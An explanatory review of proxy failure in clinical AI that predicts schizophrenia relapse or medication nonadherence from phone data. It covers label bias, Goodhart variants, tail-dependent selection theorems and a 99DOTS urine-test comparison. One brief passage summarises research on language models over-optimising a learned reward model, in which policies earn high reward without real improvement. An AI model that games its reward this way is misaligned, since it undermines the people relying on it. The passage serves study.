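# Proxy failure in clinical AI that predicts relapse or nonadherence from behavioural data

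## What these models are meant to predict and what they are trained on

Researchers and health programmes build software that uses data from patients' phones and other devices to estimate who is about to relapse or stop taking medicine. A clinic that trusts the estimate can phone, visit or change the treatment before the patient comes to harm. Developers fit their models to behaviour that usually accompanies illness or taking medicine, because the data rarely include a direct record of either. Proxy failure occurs when optimising harder for such a substitute no longer benefits the patient's health, or damages it.

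In one hypothetical case, a woman with tuberculosis takes every tablet on time but never makes the phone calls that confirm her doses, because her husband takes the household's only phone with him each morning. Her programme's database therefore shows a long run of missed doses. In another, a man with schizophrenia answers each daily questionnaire within a minute, out of habit, so his record has no gaps even as his voices return and he sleeps less. A model that treats missing responses as the warning sign would flag the woman for a nurse's visit and miss the man.

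The construct is the clinical state a model is meant to predict, such as whether a patient took a tablet or is relapsing. A proxy is recorded data that stands in for the construct, such as a missed call.

### Two constructs that nobody observes daily

In schizophrenia, relapse means that psychotic symptoms such as delusions and hallucinations return or worsen after a period of improvement. Clinicians agree on this general meaning, but not on a threshold for what counts as a relapse. In *Definitions and drivers of relapse in patients with schizophrenia*, Olivares, Sermon and colleagues (2013) searched ten years of literature and kept 145 articles and five treatment guidelines. Only 87 of the articles defined relapse, and none of the guidelines did, possibly because guideline writers assume that a psychiatrist will recognise a relapse. That judgement may be enough in a clinic, but a developer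 needs a rule that gives each relapse a date.

The most careful rules for identifying relapse depend on a trained interviewer. On the Positive and Negative Syndrome Scale, which is common in drug trials, a rater scores 30 symptoms from 1 to 7 based on a clinical interview and reports from family or staff. In the three trials behind *Trajectories and changes in individual items of positive and negative syndrome scale*, raters mostly repeated this every four weeks. Patients counted as having relapsed if they met any one of several criteria, including admission to a psychiatric hospital, deliberate self-injury, and a set rise in the score that held over two assessments. *Epigenetic clocks in relapse after a first episode of schizophrenia* describes visits every three months, at which staff asked about the whole period since the last visit. Visits that far apart can establish that a patient relapsed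 within a three-month period, but they are much less reliable for identifying the day, which a model that uses daily phone data has to match.

Many researchers therefore use hospital admission as a proxy for relapse. Of the 87 publications with a definition, 54 mentioned admission, and in 31 of 56 instances it was all or part of the definition of relapse. Olivares and colleagues judged it a useful proxy for studies of routine care (three of the four worked for the drug maker Janssen). *Predicting time to relapse in patients with schizophrenia*, a Swedish cohort study, shows its limits. The study counted psychiatric stays of seven days or more as relapses, but the researchers could not tell whether symptoms had worsened in those stays, and their rule missed shorter stays and every relapse treated without admission.

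The definition of relapse can change a study's results. Cristarella, Castillon and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of schizophrenia relapse definition on the comparative effectiveness*, found twelve definitions across 35 observational studies, ranging from admission for any cause to a change of medication. Five of the studies gave no definition. When they compared injected with oral antipsychotics over one year, the four available estimates differed too much to combine, with 91% of the variation between them reflecting real differences rather than chance. The two studies that counted schizophrenia-related admissions and emergency visits agreed closely, with a risk about a third lower on injections, but the two that used hospitalisation in general still diverged. Four studies are limited evidence, and the agreement may partly reflect sample size, since one of the agreeing pair had 45,625 patients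 and the other had 218. Even so, a model trained to predict "relapse" from one of these datasets predicts something different from a model trained on another.

Nonadherence is easier to define than relapse, but no easier to observe. The World Health Organization describes adherence as how far a person's medicine-taking matches the prescribed regimen. *Missing signposts on the roadmap to quality* observes that this wording leaves each research team to choose its own variables. A more exact European taxonomy, set out in *Persistence as a Robust Indicator of Medication Adherence-Related Quality and Performance*, divides adherence into initiation (the patient takes a first dose), implementation (how closely the dosing follows the prescription while treatment lasts) and discontinuation. Persistence is the time from the first dose to the last.

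*Longitudinal analysis of safety and medication adherence of patients* expresses implementation, persistence and adherence as daily probabilities. Implementation is the chance that someone still on treatment takes every dose due that day, persistence is the chance of still being on treatment, and adherence is the product of the two. If 80% of patients are still on a drug at day 200, and 90% of those take all of that day's doses, adherence on day 200 is 72%. A patient who forgets a dose needs different help from one who has stopped treatment, but on any given day both appear in a dose log as a missing entry.

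No one watches most patients take their medication. A urine test for the drug can serve as a reference measurement, meaning a more direct test of the construct that can be used to check a proxy, but it requires a sample and covers only a limited period.

Nonadherence and relapse also overlap. In one study of patients recently diagnosed with schizophrenia, cited by Olivares and colleagues, 69% of the nonadherent patients relapsed, compared with 18% of the adherent ones. Missed medication is therefore a good clue to relapse, but some nonadherent patients did not relapse and some adherent patients did, so even a perfect record of doses would not show exactly who relapsed.

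### The usual stand-ins

Besides hospital admission, developers use a few measures that devices and pharmacies already record. App engagement is the number of sessions or minutes a patient logs in a programme's app. Response latency is the time a person takes to answer a prompt or perform a task on a device. It may lengthen as an illness returns, but also when the person is working a night shift or using an old phone.

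A missed check-in is a scheduled report, such as a daily call or short questionnaire, that never arrived. Even a willing patient may miss one because of the steps required to answer. In *Demographic and socioeconomic determinants of adherence in digital patient-reported outcomes*, people who had already consented had to register an account, create a password and verify an e-mail address before they saw any questions, because German privacy and medical-device rules required it. The study counted those who consented but never answered as a separate group. In a dataset that held only the answers, they would appear as non-responders, whatever their health.

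Electronic pillboxes log each opening. They are a type of digital adherence technology, which infers that a patient has taken a dose from something the patient does with a phone, a label or a box. The inference can be wrong in either direction. A patient who opens the box but leaves the tablet appears to have taken it, while one who takes out a week's supply at once appears to miss six days.

Pharmacy refills are an even coarser measure. *Adherence to secondary preventive treatment following myocardial infarction* calculates the percentage of days in a period for which heart attack patients had tablets available, and calls 80% or more high implementation. It counts patients as persistent with treatment if they collect the next supply within 45 days of the last one running out, even though they could have gone six weeks without a tablet.

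### Four places where a proxy can enter

How much harm a poor proxy does depends on how the model uses it. It may be a feature, which is an input the model uses to make predictions. For example, developers might train a model to predict urine test results, the label, using reply speed as a feature. Training gives reply speed weight only to the extent that it helps predict those results, so its weight shrinks towards zero if the two are unrelated. A poor feature is therefore mostly harmless when the label is sound, at least while patients keep behaving as they did in the training data.

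The label is the recorded outcome that developers train the model to predict. If the label is a missed call, the model learns to predict missed calls. *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI* (Thomas and Uminsky, 2020) retells a case from stroke research by Mullainathan and Obermeyer. Accidental injury, a benign breast lump and colonoscopy were among the strongest predictors of a future stroke in patients' medical records, though none of them makes sense as a cause. The label was a billing code, which appears only when someone has access to care, seeks it, and gets the right tests. The odd predictors revealed that the model had, to a large extent, picked out people who use health care a lot.

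A proxy can also be the quantity that an intervention policy maximises. Such a policy is a rule, often a computed one, for deciding whom to phone or which reminder to send. *Proxyeconomics, a theory and model of proxy-based competition and cultural evolution* describes the general case, in which a designer codes an abstract goal as a single score and the system picks the option that scores highest. If the score is the number of answered prompts, the policy will favour patients who are easily nudged into answering, and these may not be the patients whom a nudge helps.

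Finally, a proxy can be the measure of success, as when an evaluation counts logged doses or completed check-ins. The same quantity can serve all four purposes in one programme. Staff can then train a model on missed calls, work to raise the number of calls, and report that calls went up, even if no one has tested for the drug or interviewed a patient.

### What the accuracy figures measure

Studies of these models report a few standard figures. In an invented example, a model monitors 1,000 patients for a month, and 20 of them relapse. It raises 112 alerts, 14 for patients who relapse and 98 for patients who do not.

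| Measure | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | Share of real cases that the model flags | 14 of 20, or 70% |
| Specificity | Share of non-cases that the model leaves alone | 882 of 980, or 90% |
| Share of alerts that are right | Share of flagged patients who are real cases | 14 of 112, or 12.5% |
| AUC | Chance that a random case gets a higher score than a random non-case; 0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect | Needs every patient's score, not only the alerts |

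Although sensitivity and specificity look respectable here, seven in eight alerts are false because relapse is rare. If 200 of the 1,000 patients relapsed and sensitivity and specificity stayed the same, 64% of alerts would be right. AUC also doesn't depend on how common relapse is, so a model with a high AUC can still produce so many false alerts that a nurse soon learns to ignore them.

Sensitivity can also be lower than expected outside the setting where a model was built. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) cites an outside evaluation of a widely deployed hospital model for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The model missed 67% of the patients with sepsis while raising alerts on 18% of all inpatients.

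Every figure in the table rests on the assumption that the label is correct. Suppose that over 1,000 treatment days, patients miss 100 doses and no confirming call arrives on 200 days. On 80 of those 200 days the patient missed the dose, and on the other 120 the patient took the tablet but did not phone. A model that predicted perfectly which days would have no call would score 100% on sensitivity and specificity, with an AUC of 1. Judged against the doses, it would catch 80 of the 100 missed ones, and 120 of its 200 alerts would be false. Its scores against the label would be the same if patients had missed doses on all 200 days, so those scores cannot show whether the label is wrong. Training on more data of the same kind would only bring the model's predictions closer to the label.

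Label errors do less damage when they are random than when the features predict them. If flat batteries erase one in ten pillbox records, regardless of the patient, a model can still rank patients correctly by risk. But if the missing calls come from people without their own phone, the model can score well by learning who shares a phone.

### Goodhart's law

Nothing described so far changes the patients' behaviour. Goodhart's law concerns what happens when someone uses a measure for control. In 1970, when Charles Goodhart was an economist at the Bank of England, the Bank's research found a stable relation between the amount of money people held, their incomes and interest rates. The Bank used the finding as one argument for lifting direct controls on lending. As Goodhart (1997) recalls in *Whither Now?*, the relation for the broad measure of money broke down within a couple of years. He attributes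 much of this to the new rules, under which banks competed for deposits by offering better interest, so deposits grew for reasons unrelated to incomes. The relation for the narrower measure remained stable. He noticed that in other countries, too, the relation that broke down most clearly was almost always the one for the central bank's preferred measure.

Goodhart made the observation in what he calls a "jocular footnote" for a 1975 conference at the Reserve Bank of Australia. *The Issue of Proxies and Choice Architectures* quotes his original wording, that a statistical pattern "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The best-known version, that a measure "ceases to be a good measure" once it becomes a target, comes from *‘Improving ratings’* (1997), by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, which is about the auditing of British universities.

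A proxy can fail without anyone cheating. A patient who opens a pillbox to silence its alarm, for example, may not mean to deceive anyone. *Building less-flawed metrics* distinguishes Goodhart's point, that inferences about a system fail when its rules change, from the social scientist Donald Campbell's, that people exploit the metrics used to judge them.

Thomas and Uminsky argue that machine learning is unusually exposed to Goodhart's law, because training a model means optimising a measure, which by definition makes the measure a target. That is true of the model, but patients come under pressure only when a clinic acts on its predictions of missed calls, or when a policy aims to raise the number of calls.

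Measurement error is any difference, random or systematic, between a proxy and its construct. Unlike proxy failure, it exists even when nobody is trying to improve anything. A pillbox log that overstates doses by a tenth has measurement error, and a researcher who knows the size of the error can correct for it. Proxy failure occurs if the programme then sends reminders until the box is opened, and openings rise but the drug appears in no more urine samples than before. The earlier correction then no longer applies. The mechanisms of proxy failure vary, and not all of them require patients to react.

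### Four questions to put to the evidence

Claims about proxy failure often run together several things that need separate proof. Four questions keep them apart.

1. Does the proxy differ from the construct? A study can answer this by comparing the two in the same patients, for instance call records with urine tests.
2. Does the model learn the difference? That takes a check of its predictions, and not only of its inputs, against a reference measurement.
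3. Does stronger optimisation widen the difference? Researchers have to compare weaker with stronger pursuit of the proxy and measure the construct under both.
4. Are patients worse off? Only health outcomes can settle this, preferably from a trial that assigned patients at random to care with and without the system.

Answering yes to one of these questions does not mean the answer to the next is also yes. A proxy can differ from the construct in ways that the features do not reveal. Even if a model learns a difference, it may do no harm because clinicians check each alert before acting. Good predictions do not guarantee benefit either. Liu and colleagues cite a Wisconsin system that predicts which pupils will drop out of school, which an observational study suggested had weak or no effect on pupils' outcomes.

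## Theory: how pursuing a proxy can lead away from the patient's state

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four mechanisms behind Goodhart's law. Choosing patients with extreme scores also selects for error in the score (regressional). Extreme values of a proxy may lie outside the range where anyone has observed its relation to the construct (extremal). An intervention can raise the proxy without changing the construct (causal), and people can act on the measure for their own reasons (adversarial).

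Their paper has no clinical cases, so the clinical examples here are hypothetical unless a study is named. The theory is mostly relevant to the second and third of the four questions. It shows what has to be true for a model to learn the error in a proxy, and for stronger optimisation to make that error matter more. It cannot show whether any real patients are worse off.

### Selecting on a noisy score

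Suppose a clinic gives each patient with schizophrenia a weekly relapse score based on phone data. The score M is the patient's real deterioration G plus an error e, which comes from things like night shifts and flat batteries. G and e are independent and normally distributed with mean zero. The clinic sees only M and wants to know how much deterioration to expect in a patient who scores m.

To find out, subtract a multiple k of the score from the deterioration, and choose k so that the remainder, G − kM, has no covariance with M. The covariance of G with M is var(G), because the error is independent of G. The variance of M is var(G) + var(e). The covariance of the remainder with M is therefore var(G) − k(var(G) + var(e)), which is zero when

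k = var(G) / (var(G) + var(e)).

Because everything here is normal, zero covariance means that the remainder is independent of the score, so its average is zero at every score. The expected deterioration at a score of m is then

E[G | M = m] = m × var(G) / (var(G) + var(e)).

If deterioration and error have equal variances, the expected deterioration is half the score. Patients who score 4 points above average have deteriorated by 2 points on average, and the other 2 points are error. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. Manheim and Garrabrant regard it as unavoidable with any inexact measure.

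Regression to the mean is also the easiest of the four mechanisms to deal with. *Embedded Agency* (2019) recommends applying Bayes' rule, which here means halving every score. A clinic that only wants to decide whom to visit can skip this step, because halving every score leaves their order unchanged. Patients with a score of 6 are still worse off on average than patients with a score of 4, by 1 point instead of 2. If regression to the mean is the only problem, the proxy is still useful, because the 20 highest scorers will be less ill than their scores suggest but more ill than 20 patients picked at random.

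For this reason, some people doubt that it belongs under Goodhart's law. *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, a response to an earlier version of the list, objects that the original law doesn't seem to be about this effect, and that any definition wide enough to include it would be very broad. The objection is reasonable because, by the definitions used so far, a noisy score that still ranks patients correctly has measurement error but has not yet failed.

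The result changes if the error depends on the patient's state. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, work out the normal case with a covariance c between construct and error. The multiplier becomes

(var(G) + c) / (var(G) + var(e) + 2c).

They prove that selecting ever higher scores still raises the construct without limit if the construct varies more than the error. Otherwise, the multiplier can be negative. With a variance of 1 for deterioration, 4 for the error and a covariance of −1.5, it is −0.25, so patients with higher scores have deteriorated less on average. This could happen if a score counted distressed messages and the sickest patients stopped writing. However, such a score would also be negatively correlated with deterioration in ordinary data, so a developer who compared it with clinical interviews would notice the problem before using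 it.

### Errors with heavy tails

The tail of a distribution describes how quickly values become less likely as they get larger. Under a normal distribution, very large errors almost never happen. In a power-law tail, the probability falls by only a fixed factor each time the value doubles, so errors many times the usual size still occur. Phone data can contain such errors, as when someone falls asleep with an app open and it logs eight hours of use.

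El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that the effect of strong selection depends on this tail. They keep the model M = G + e, with G and e independent, and study the top scorers as the selected share shrinks towards zero. For power laws, they assume finite variances.

| Construct | Error | Effect of stricter selection on the proxy |
|---|---|---|
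| Normal | Normal | The construct keeps rising. Among those selected, its correlation with the proxy falls towards zero, but very slowly |
| Evenly spread between 0 and 1 | Exponential | The construct rises to a plateau and stays there |
| Evenly spread between 0 and 1 | Power law | The construct rises, then falls back to the average of the whole population |
| Power law | Power law with a thinner tail than the construct's | The proxy becomes a nearly perfect guide |
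| Power law | Power law with a thicker tail than the construct's | Among those selected, proxy and construct become negatively correlated |

The third row is the most relevant to a clinic. Because the construct has an upper limit and the error does not, only a huge error can produce a score above a certain point. Suppose a programme ranks 10,000 patients by minutes of phone use at night, as a sign of sleeplessness, and visits the top ten. All ten may be people who fell asleep with an app running, who are as likely to be relapsing as anyone else. In that case, a less strict rule, such as visiting the top 500, would have found more relapses per visit.

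The correlation between score and real deterioration can even turn negative among the selected patients. A patient with little deterioration needs a larger error to reach the cut-off. If errors follow a power law, those that exceed a large minimum tend to exceed it by an amount proportional to that minimum. The selected patients with the least deterioration therefore tend to overshoot the cut-off by the most and rank highest.

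El-Mhamdi and Hoang call the effect weak when further optimisation is useless, and strong when it does harm. Majka and El-Mhamdi use the same words differently, based on where the construct ends up:

- **No Goodhart effect:** the proxy stays informative and the construct reaches its maximum.
- **Benign:** the correlation fades, but the construct still reaches its maximum. The normal case is an example.
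- **Weak:** the construct stays below some level short of its maximum.
- **Strong:** the construct falls to its minimum.

The case in the third row of the table therefore counts as strong in the 2024 paper, because the construct falls from its peak, but as weak in the 2025 paper, because it falls only to the average. When the error is independent and the construct is bounded, selecting for extreme values of the proxy ends up no worse than choosing at random.

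Selection can do worse than random only if large errors occur mainly in patients who are doing badly. Majka and El-Mhamdi give an example in which the construct follows an exponential distribution and the error tends to be largest where the construct is smallest. As the cut-off rises, the expected construct shrinks towards zero, its minimum. Unexpectedly, it shrinks faster when the error's tail is lighter. El-Mhamdi and Hoang give another example, in which the construct falls without limit even though the error averages zero at every level of the construct. A clinical version might use app activity as a sign that a patient is well. If people use the app all night in the first sleepless days of a relapse, the patients in most danger will look the most engaged.

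A high overall correlation does not rule out these problems. For thick-tailed errors, El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest a rough limit on how selective a programme can safely be. With a correlation of 0.9 between proxy and construct, selecting fewer than about the top half can be counterproductive. With 0.99, the limit is about the top 14%, and selecting the top 1% safely requires a correlation of 0.99995. Nurses usually have time for only a small share of patients, so few clinical programmes could use a proxy under those limits. But the limits do not apply to normally distributed errors, for which stricter selection always raises the expected value of the construct.

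El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulated a recommender system that showed a user content for 100 rounds, while the user's stated preference drifted towards whatever they had already seen. The proxy, a score used to choose between recommenders, underestimated this drift. Across 100,000 candidate settings, the score had a correlation of 0.8 with the user's real satisfaction. Yet the setting with the highest score (61,099) achieved only 986 in real satisfaction, compared with 56,539 for the best setting. The researchers do not consider such a simple model compelling evidence of what happens in practice. But a policy that chooses which reminders to send could fail in the same way if its developers test it on old data, in which patients' habits cannot respond to the policy.

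Limiting how far a new policy departs from the old one may not prevent proxy failure. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies language models trained on a reward learned from human ratings, with a penalty for straying from the original model. If the reward's error has a light tail, loosening the penalty allows real quality to rise without limit. If the tail is heavy, some policies earn an arbitrarily high reward despite the penalty while being no better than the original. Kwa and colleagues' measurements of actual reward models were consistent with light tails.

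None of these papers measures the tail of a clinical proxy's error, which probably differs between proxies. A patient can miss at most 31 daily check-ins in a month, so the error in that count cannot have a true power-law tail. Response times and minutes of app use have no such low limit, and are more likely to have the heavy-tailed errors that lead to failure in these theorems.

### Outside the observed range

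In the extremal mechanism, a relation that holds for ordinary values of the proxy breaks down at unusual ones. Manheim and Garrabrant divide this mechanism into two kinds. In the first, the developer has fitted too simple a relation. Suppose most patients in the training data take between 2 and 20 seconds to answer a prompt, and each extra second goes with a slightly higher risk of relapse. A straight line fits these data well. If the real curve flattens at 30 seconds, the line will overstate the risk of everyone who takes longer, and the error will grow with the delay.

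In the second kind, a different process produces the extreme values. If a reply takes three hours, the patient probably left the phone at home rather than being slow to think. In Manheim and Garrabrant's simple model of this, G = M + x below a breakpoint a and G = M + y above it. Data from below the breakpoint can establish x precisely but contain no information about y.

*Embedded Agency* compares the regressional and extremal mechanisms to interpolation and extrapolation, and describes the extremal one as harder to anticipate because the change can be sharp and come with little warning. The usual test on patients held out from the same dataset would not reveal this change, since those patients fall in the same range as the training data. Both kinds can affect a model that only makes predictions, when it is used on patients unlike those in its training data. They become more likely when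 a clinic acts only on the most extreme scores, or when a policy searches for the action that raises the proxy most.

### Raising the proxy without changing the construct

Regressional and extremal errors arise from selection alone, as when a clinic uses missed calls to choose which patients to visit. If the clinic instead sends reminders so that patients make more calls, it changes what produces the calls, and they may no longer indicate whether patients took their doses. Manheim and Garrabrant describe three ways this causal mechanism can work, none of which requires noisy data or a mistaken model.

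The clinic may act on a step between the construct and the proxy. With an electronic pillbox, the construct is whether patients take their doses, the proxy is the log of lid openings, and the step between them is opening the lid. If the box sounds an alarm until the lid is opened, and the alarm is annoying enough, every patient will open the box every day, and the log will no longer help the clinic find those who are missing doses.

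The clinic may also change the proxy directly. For example, a software update might record a dose as taken whenever a phone has been offline, to avoid false alarms. Recorded adherence rises immediately, though no patient has changed their behaviour.

Finally, the programme may act on a shared cause of the proxy and the construct. People with a daily routine are more likely both to take their tablets and to make their check-in calls. If a support worker helps every patient establish a routine, doses and calls both rise, and patients benefit. But routine then differs less between patients, so the remaining missed calls mostly reflect other things, such as poor phone coverage, and calls become a worse guide to doses. A falling correlation between proxy and construct is therefore not in itself evidence of harm, although it means that pushing for more calls will probably achieve little.

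### People who act on the measure

Patients, staff and suppliers have their own aims, and some know how the programme measures success. A patient who doesn't want a nurse to visit can phone every evening without taking the tablet. Manheim and Garrabrant call this adversarial, because someone with a different goal changes what the proxy means.

Someone may distort the proxy before the programme makes any choice. Suppose a health service plans to buy whichever adherence app records the highest share of doses. A supplier that knows this can make the confirm button so easy to press that patients tap it while clearing their notifications. The recorded share then reflects both adherence and the ease of the button, so the health service partly selects for an easy button when it picks the app with the highest share. This resembles the pattern that Manheim and Garrabrant name after Campbell, in which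 one party anticipates how another will select.

In other cases, the programme creates the motive. Manheim and Garrabrant call this a cobra effect, after a possibly untrue story that a bounty on dead cobras in colonial India led people to breed them. A clinic paid for each confirmed dose might have its staff make the confirming calls on patients' behalf. The staff may not see this as cheating, particularly if they believe their patients are taking the tablets anyway.

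Competition between clinics could strengthen the pressure. *Proxyeconomics, the inevitable corruption of proxy-based competition* (Braganza, 2019) simulates agents that compete on a proxy, where those with low scores risk being replaced by copies of the winners. Working practices therefore spread if they raise the proxy, whether or not they serve the goal. Braganza describes the quality of the proxy by the cosine of an angle between proxy and goal. At 1 the two coincide, at 0 a practice aimed purely at the proxy does nothing for the goal, and below 0 it damages the goal. The simulated system settles short of complete collapse, at a level of corruption that depends on the quality of the proxy and on how much the agents care about the goal for its own sake. If clinics behave similarly, staff who care about their patients would limit the damage from a poor target, but the model has not been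 fitted to clinical data.

### How a model learns the error in its label

A model can also go wrong when nobody reacts to it, if the error in its label follows a pattern that its features reveal. Suppose the construct is nonadherence and the label is a missed check-in. For a patient with features x, let r(x) be the true risk of nonadherence. Let s(x) be the chance that such a patient misses the check-in if nonadherent, and f(x) the chance of missing it if adherent. A missed check-in can come about in two ways. The patient is nonadherent and misses it, with probability r(x)s(x), or is adherent and misses it anyway, with probability (1 − r(x))f(x). The two cannot both be true, so the probabilities add up:

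P(missed check-in | x) = r(x)s(x) + (1 − r(x))f(x).

A model trained on missed check-ins estimates the probability that a patient misses a check-in. This equals the probability of nonadherence, r(x), only if nonadherent patients always miss their check-ins and adherent patients never do.

In an invented example, a programme has 1,000 patients in two groups of 500. In group A, 10% of patients are nonadherent, and adherent patients miss 5% of check-ins. In group B, only 5% are nonadherent, but most households share one phone, so adherent patients miss 40% of check-ins. Nonadherent patients miss 80% in both groups. The formula gives the share of missed check-ins:

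- Group A: 0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.05 = 12.5%
- Group B: 0.05 × 0.80 + 0.95 × 0.40 = 42%

The programme can make 200 home visits. A model that cannot distinguish the groups gives everyone the same score, so the choice of whom to visit is random. Once the model has learned to distinguish them, it gives every patient in B the higher score, and all the visits go to B.

| How the programme chooses 200 patients | Missed check-ins among them | Nonadherent patients among them |
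|---|---|---|
| At random | About 55 | 15 |
| Highest predicted chance of a missed check-in (all in group B) | 84 | 10 |
| All in group A | 25 | 20 |

The model that can tell the groups apart finds 50% more of the missed check-ins it was trained to predict than the model that cannot, but a third fewer of the nonadherent patients the programme wants to find. Its AUC for missed check-ins is 0.69, compared with 0.5 for the other model, so a developer who saw only the check-in data would report an improvement. However, its AUC for nonadherence is 0.41, also compared with 0.5.

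A smaller difference between the groups would also reverse the order. With the other numbers unchanged, group B overtakes group A in missed check-ins once its adherent patients miss more than about 9% of check-ins, compared with 5% in group A. Information about individual patients would help only partly. At the original rates, a patient in group A would need a true risk of about 49% before the model ranked them above a typical patient in group B, whose risk is 5%.

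Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2023), in *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink*, prove a general version of this result. If, among patients who are alike on all the model's other features, a further feature correlates with the label in one direction and with the construct in the other, adding it makes predictions of the construct worse, or at best no better. They measure accuracy by squared error and assume that the prediction changes linearly with the feature. Membership of group B meets the condition because it correlates with more missed check-ins and less nonadherence.

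Their main example, about arrests and crime, shows that a feature can do this even if it has no influence on the construct. A similar example for adherence would be two patients who each missed ten calls last month, one of whom shares a phone. Sharing the phone explains some of that patient's missed calls, so the patient has probably missed fewer doses than the other. But the patient who shares will probably miss more calls than the other next month. A model that has phone sharing as an input will correctly predict this, and so rank the two patients in the wrong order for missed doses.

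Zanger-Tishler and colleagues also tested the idea on health data, using a synthetic copy of records from a well-known audit of an algorithm that selects patients for extra care. They trained two models to predict future medical costs, a proxy for need. One used 150 predictors, including past costs and demographic details, and the other used only the 128 that described current health. At every programme size, the smaller model selected more patients who had at least three chronic diseases the following year. For medical costs, this answers the second question, whether a model learns the difference between proxy and construct. It is not evidence about phone data, where the features and errors differ.

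### When an imperfect label still ranks patients correctly

If s and f are the same for everyone, the formula simplifies to

P(missed check-in | x) = f + (s − f) × r(x).

As long as s is greater than f, the chance of a missed check-in rises with the true risk of nonadherence. A model that predicts missed check-ins perfectly will then rank patients correctly by that risk, even if missed check-ins look like a poor label. Suppose adherent patients miss 5% of check-ins in both groups. The share of missed check-ins is then 12.5% in group A and 8.75% in group B, so the model assigns all 200 visits to group A, and the visits find 20 nonadherent patients. *Noise tolerance of learning to rank under class-conditional label noise* (2022) reports the same property for ranking in general, when the error rates depend only on the true class.

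*Counterfactual Prediction Under Outcome Measurement Error* (Guerdan, Coston and colleagues, 2023) uses an equivalent formula and also requires s to exceed f. If f were larger than s, the ranking would reverse. This could happen if patients who had stopped treatment answered every check-in to avoid a visit, while adherent patients no longer bothered to answer.

Their analysis also suggests that error rates often differ between patients. They reexamined medical cost as a proxy for need in data from the same audit. Outside the extra-care programme, cost wrongly indicated need in 37% of patients without need and correctly indicated it in 61% of patients with need. Inside the programme, the figures were 64% and 87%. They consider this consistent with closer medical supervision, which raises costs whatever the patient's need. Acting on a prediction can therefore change the label.

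Unequal error rates don't always spoil the ranking, as the 9% threshold in the example shows. *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (2016) proves that, under a broad range of errors that vary from case to case, the faulty label keeps cases in the same order of risk as the true one. For proxies measured on a scale, such as the share of days with a logged dose, *Hierarchical Bayesian Models to Mitigate Systematic Disparities in Prediction with Proxy Outcomes* (2024) shows that in linear regression, an error uncorrelated with both the features and the construct leaves the expected coefficients unchanged, while a correlated error distorts the predictions systematically.

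Even when the order is right, the predicted probabilities may not match the risk of nonadherence. If adherent patients in both groups missed 40% of check-ins, the model would predict a 44% chance of a missed check-in in group A, where the true risk of nonadherence is 10%. A clinic that treated 44% as the risk of nonadherence would overestimate it more than fourfold, and could correct the estimate only if it knew s and f.

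The guarantee also holds only if the model has enough data. If adherent patients in both groups had a 40% miss rate, group B's figure would be 42%, only 2 points below group A's. With 500 patients per group, chance typically shifts that difference by about 3 points, so the groups would appear in the wrong order in roughly one dataset in four.

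## Studies that check behavioural signals against a clinical reference

Whether a missed check-in is a good label for nonadherence depends on how often nonadherent patients miss check-ins and how often adherent patients do. To find those two rates, researchers have to record patients' behaviour and take a reference measurement from the same patients at about the same time. They have done this for adherence, mostly in tuberculosis, where a urine test can detect a recent dose. The comparisons for relapse are weaker because they rely on symptom questionnaires. Nearly all of these studies address only the first of the four questions, whether the proxy differs from the construct.

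### How 99DOTS works

Standard tuberculosis treatment requires daily tablets for about six months, and many programmes have health workers watch patients swallow them, often at a clinic. 99DOTS replaces the observer with a phone call, and India's tuberculosis programme has used it with more than 200,000 patients. The tablets come in blister packs inside an envelope, and pushing out the day's dose reveals a phone number. The patient calls it for free, and the system logs a dose for that day. Because the patient cannot see the number beforehand, a call suggests that the tablet has left the pack, but not that anyone swallowed it.

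If a patient doesn't call for a day or more, staff are supposed to contact them, ask about the missing doses, and enter any the patient reports taking. The dose record therefore mixes patients' calls with staff entries, and both depend on what the patient reports.

### Calls compared with urine tests

*Measuring Tuberculosis Medication Adherence* (Subbaraman, Thomas and colleagues, 2021) compared this record with urine tests in three Indian cities. The patients in Chennai and Vellore also had HIV, while those in Mumbai did not. Fieldworkers visited each patient once at home, unannounced and on a randomly chosen day, so that patients could not take a tablet specially for the visit.

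The urine test detects traces of isoniazid, one of the standard drugs. The sample turns purple or blue if the patient took a dose within about the past day, turns green if the last dose was one to two days ago, and stays yellow if it was earlier. The team counted a yellow result as nonadherence. In earlier studies with witnessed doses, the test was wrong for fewer than 1% of people who had taken a dose in the past day, but it missed up to 12% of those who had taken nothing for three days.

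The team could not complete a visit with 98 of the 748 enrolled patients after three attempts. Of the remaining 650, 77 (12%) were nonadherent. Because 42 of the 650 had not yet started on 99DOTS by the time of the visit, the comparison with calls covers 608 patients, 67 of them nonadherent. For each patient, the team counted the days without a call among the day of the visit and the two days before it.

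| Days without a call, out of three | Patients | Nonadherent by urine test | Share nonadherent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 138 | 9 | 6.5% |
| 1 | 211 | 11 | 5.2% |
| 2 | 68 | 10 | 14.7% |
| 3 | 191 | 37 | 19.4% |

If a programme treats silence on two or three days as a warning, it catches 47 of the 67 nonadherent patients, or 70%. But it also flags 212 patients who had the drug in their urine, so fewer than one in five of its 259 flags are correct. Picking 259 patients at random would have found about 29 of the nonadherent ones, so the calls do help identify them, though not by much for the number of visits involved.

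Of the nonadherent patients, 70% were silent (s in the earlier formula), compared with 212 of the 541 adherent patients, or 39% (f). Since s is larger than f, silent patients were more likely to be nonadherent than the others. The AUC of a yes-or-no flag is the average of its sensitivity and specificity, here 0.65.

Subbaraman and colleagues use "sensitivity" and "specificity" the other way round from most studies of prediction models. They treat adherence as the condition to detect, so their "specificity" of 70% is the share of nonadherent patients caught.

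Some of the 212 false alarms could have come from patients who had missed a single dose, since the urine test still shows the drug a day later. But the results were similar when the team also counted green samples as poor adherence. Using 14 days of calls instead of three did not improve the results either. Earlier interviews with patients and staff suggest the simpler explanation that many patients took their tablets but had a poor signal, had no phone to hand, or were tired of calling.

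### Doses entered by staff

Programmes normally use the full record, including the doses that staff enter. When these entries were included, the number of flagged patients fell from 259 to 82, and the number of nonadherent patients among them fell from 47 to 22. The share of nonadherent patients who were flagged therefore fell from 70% to 33%.
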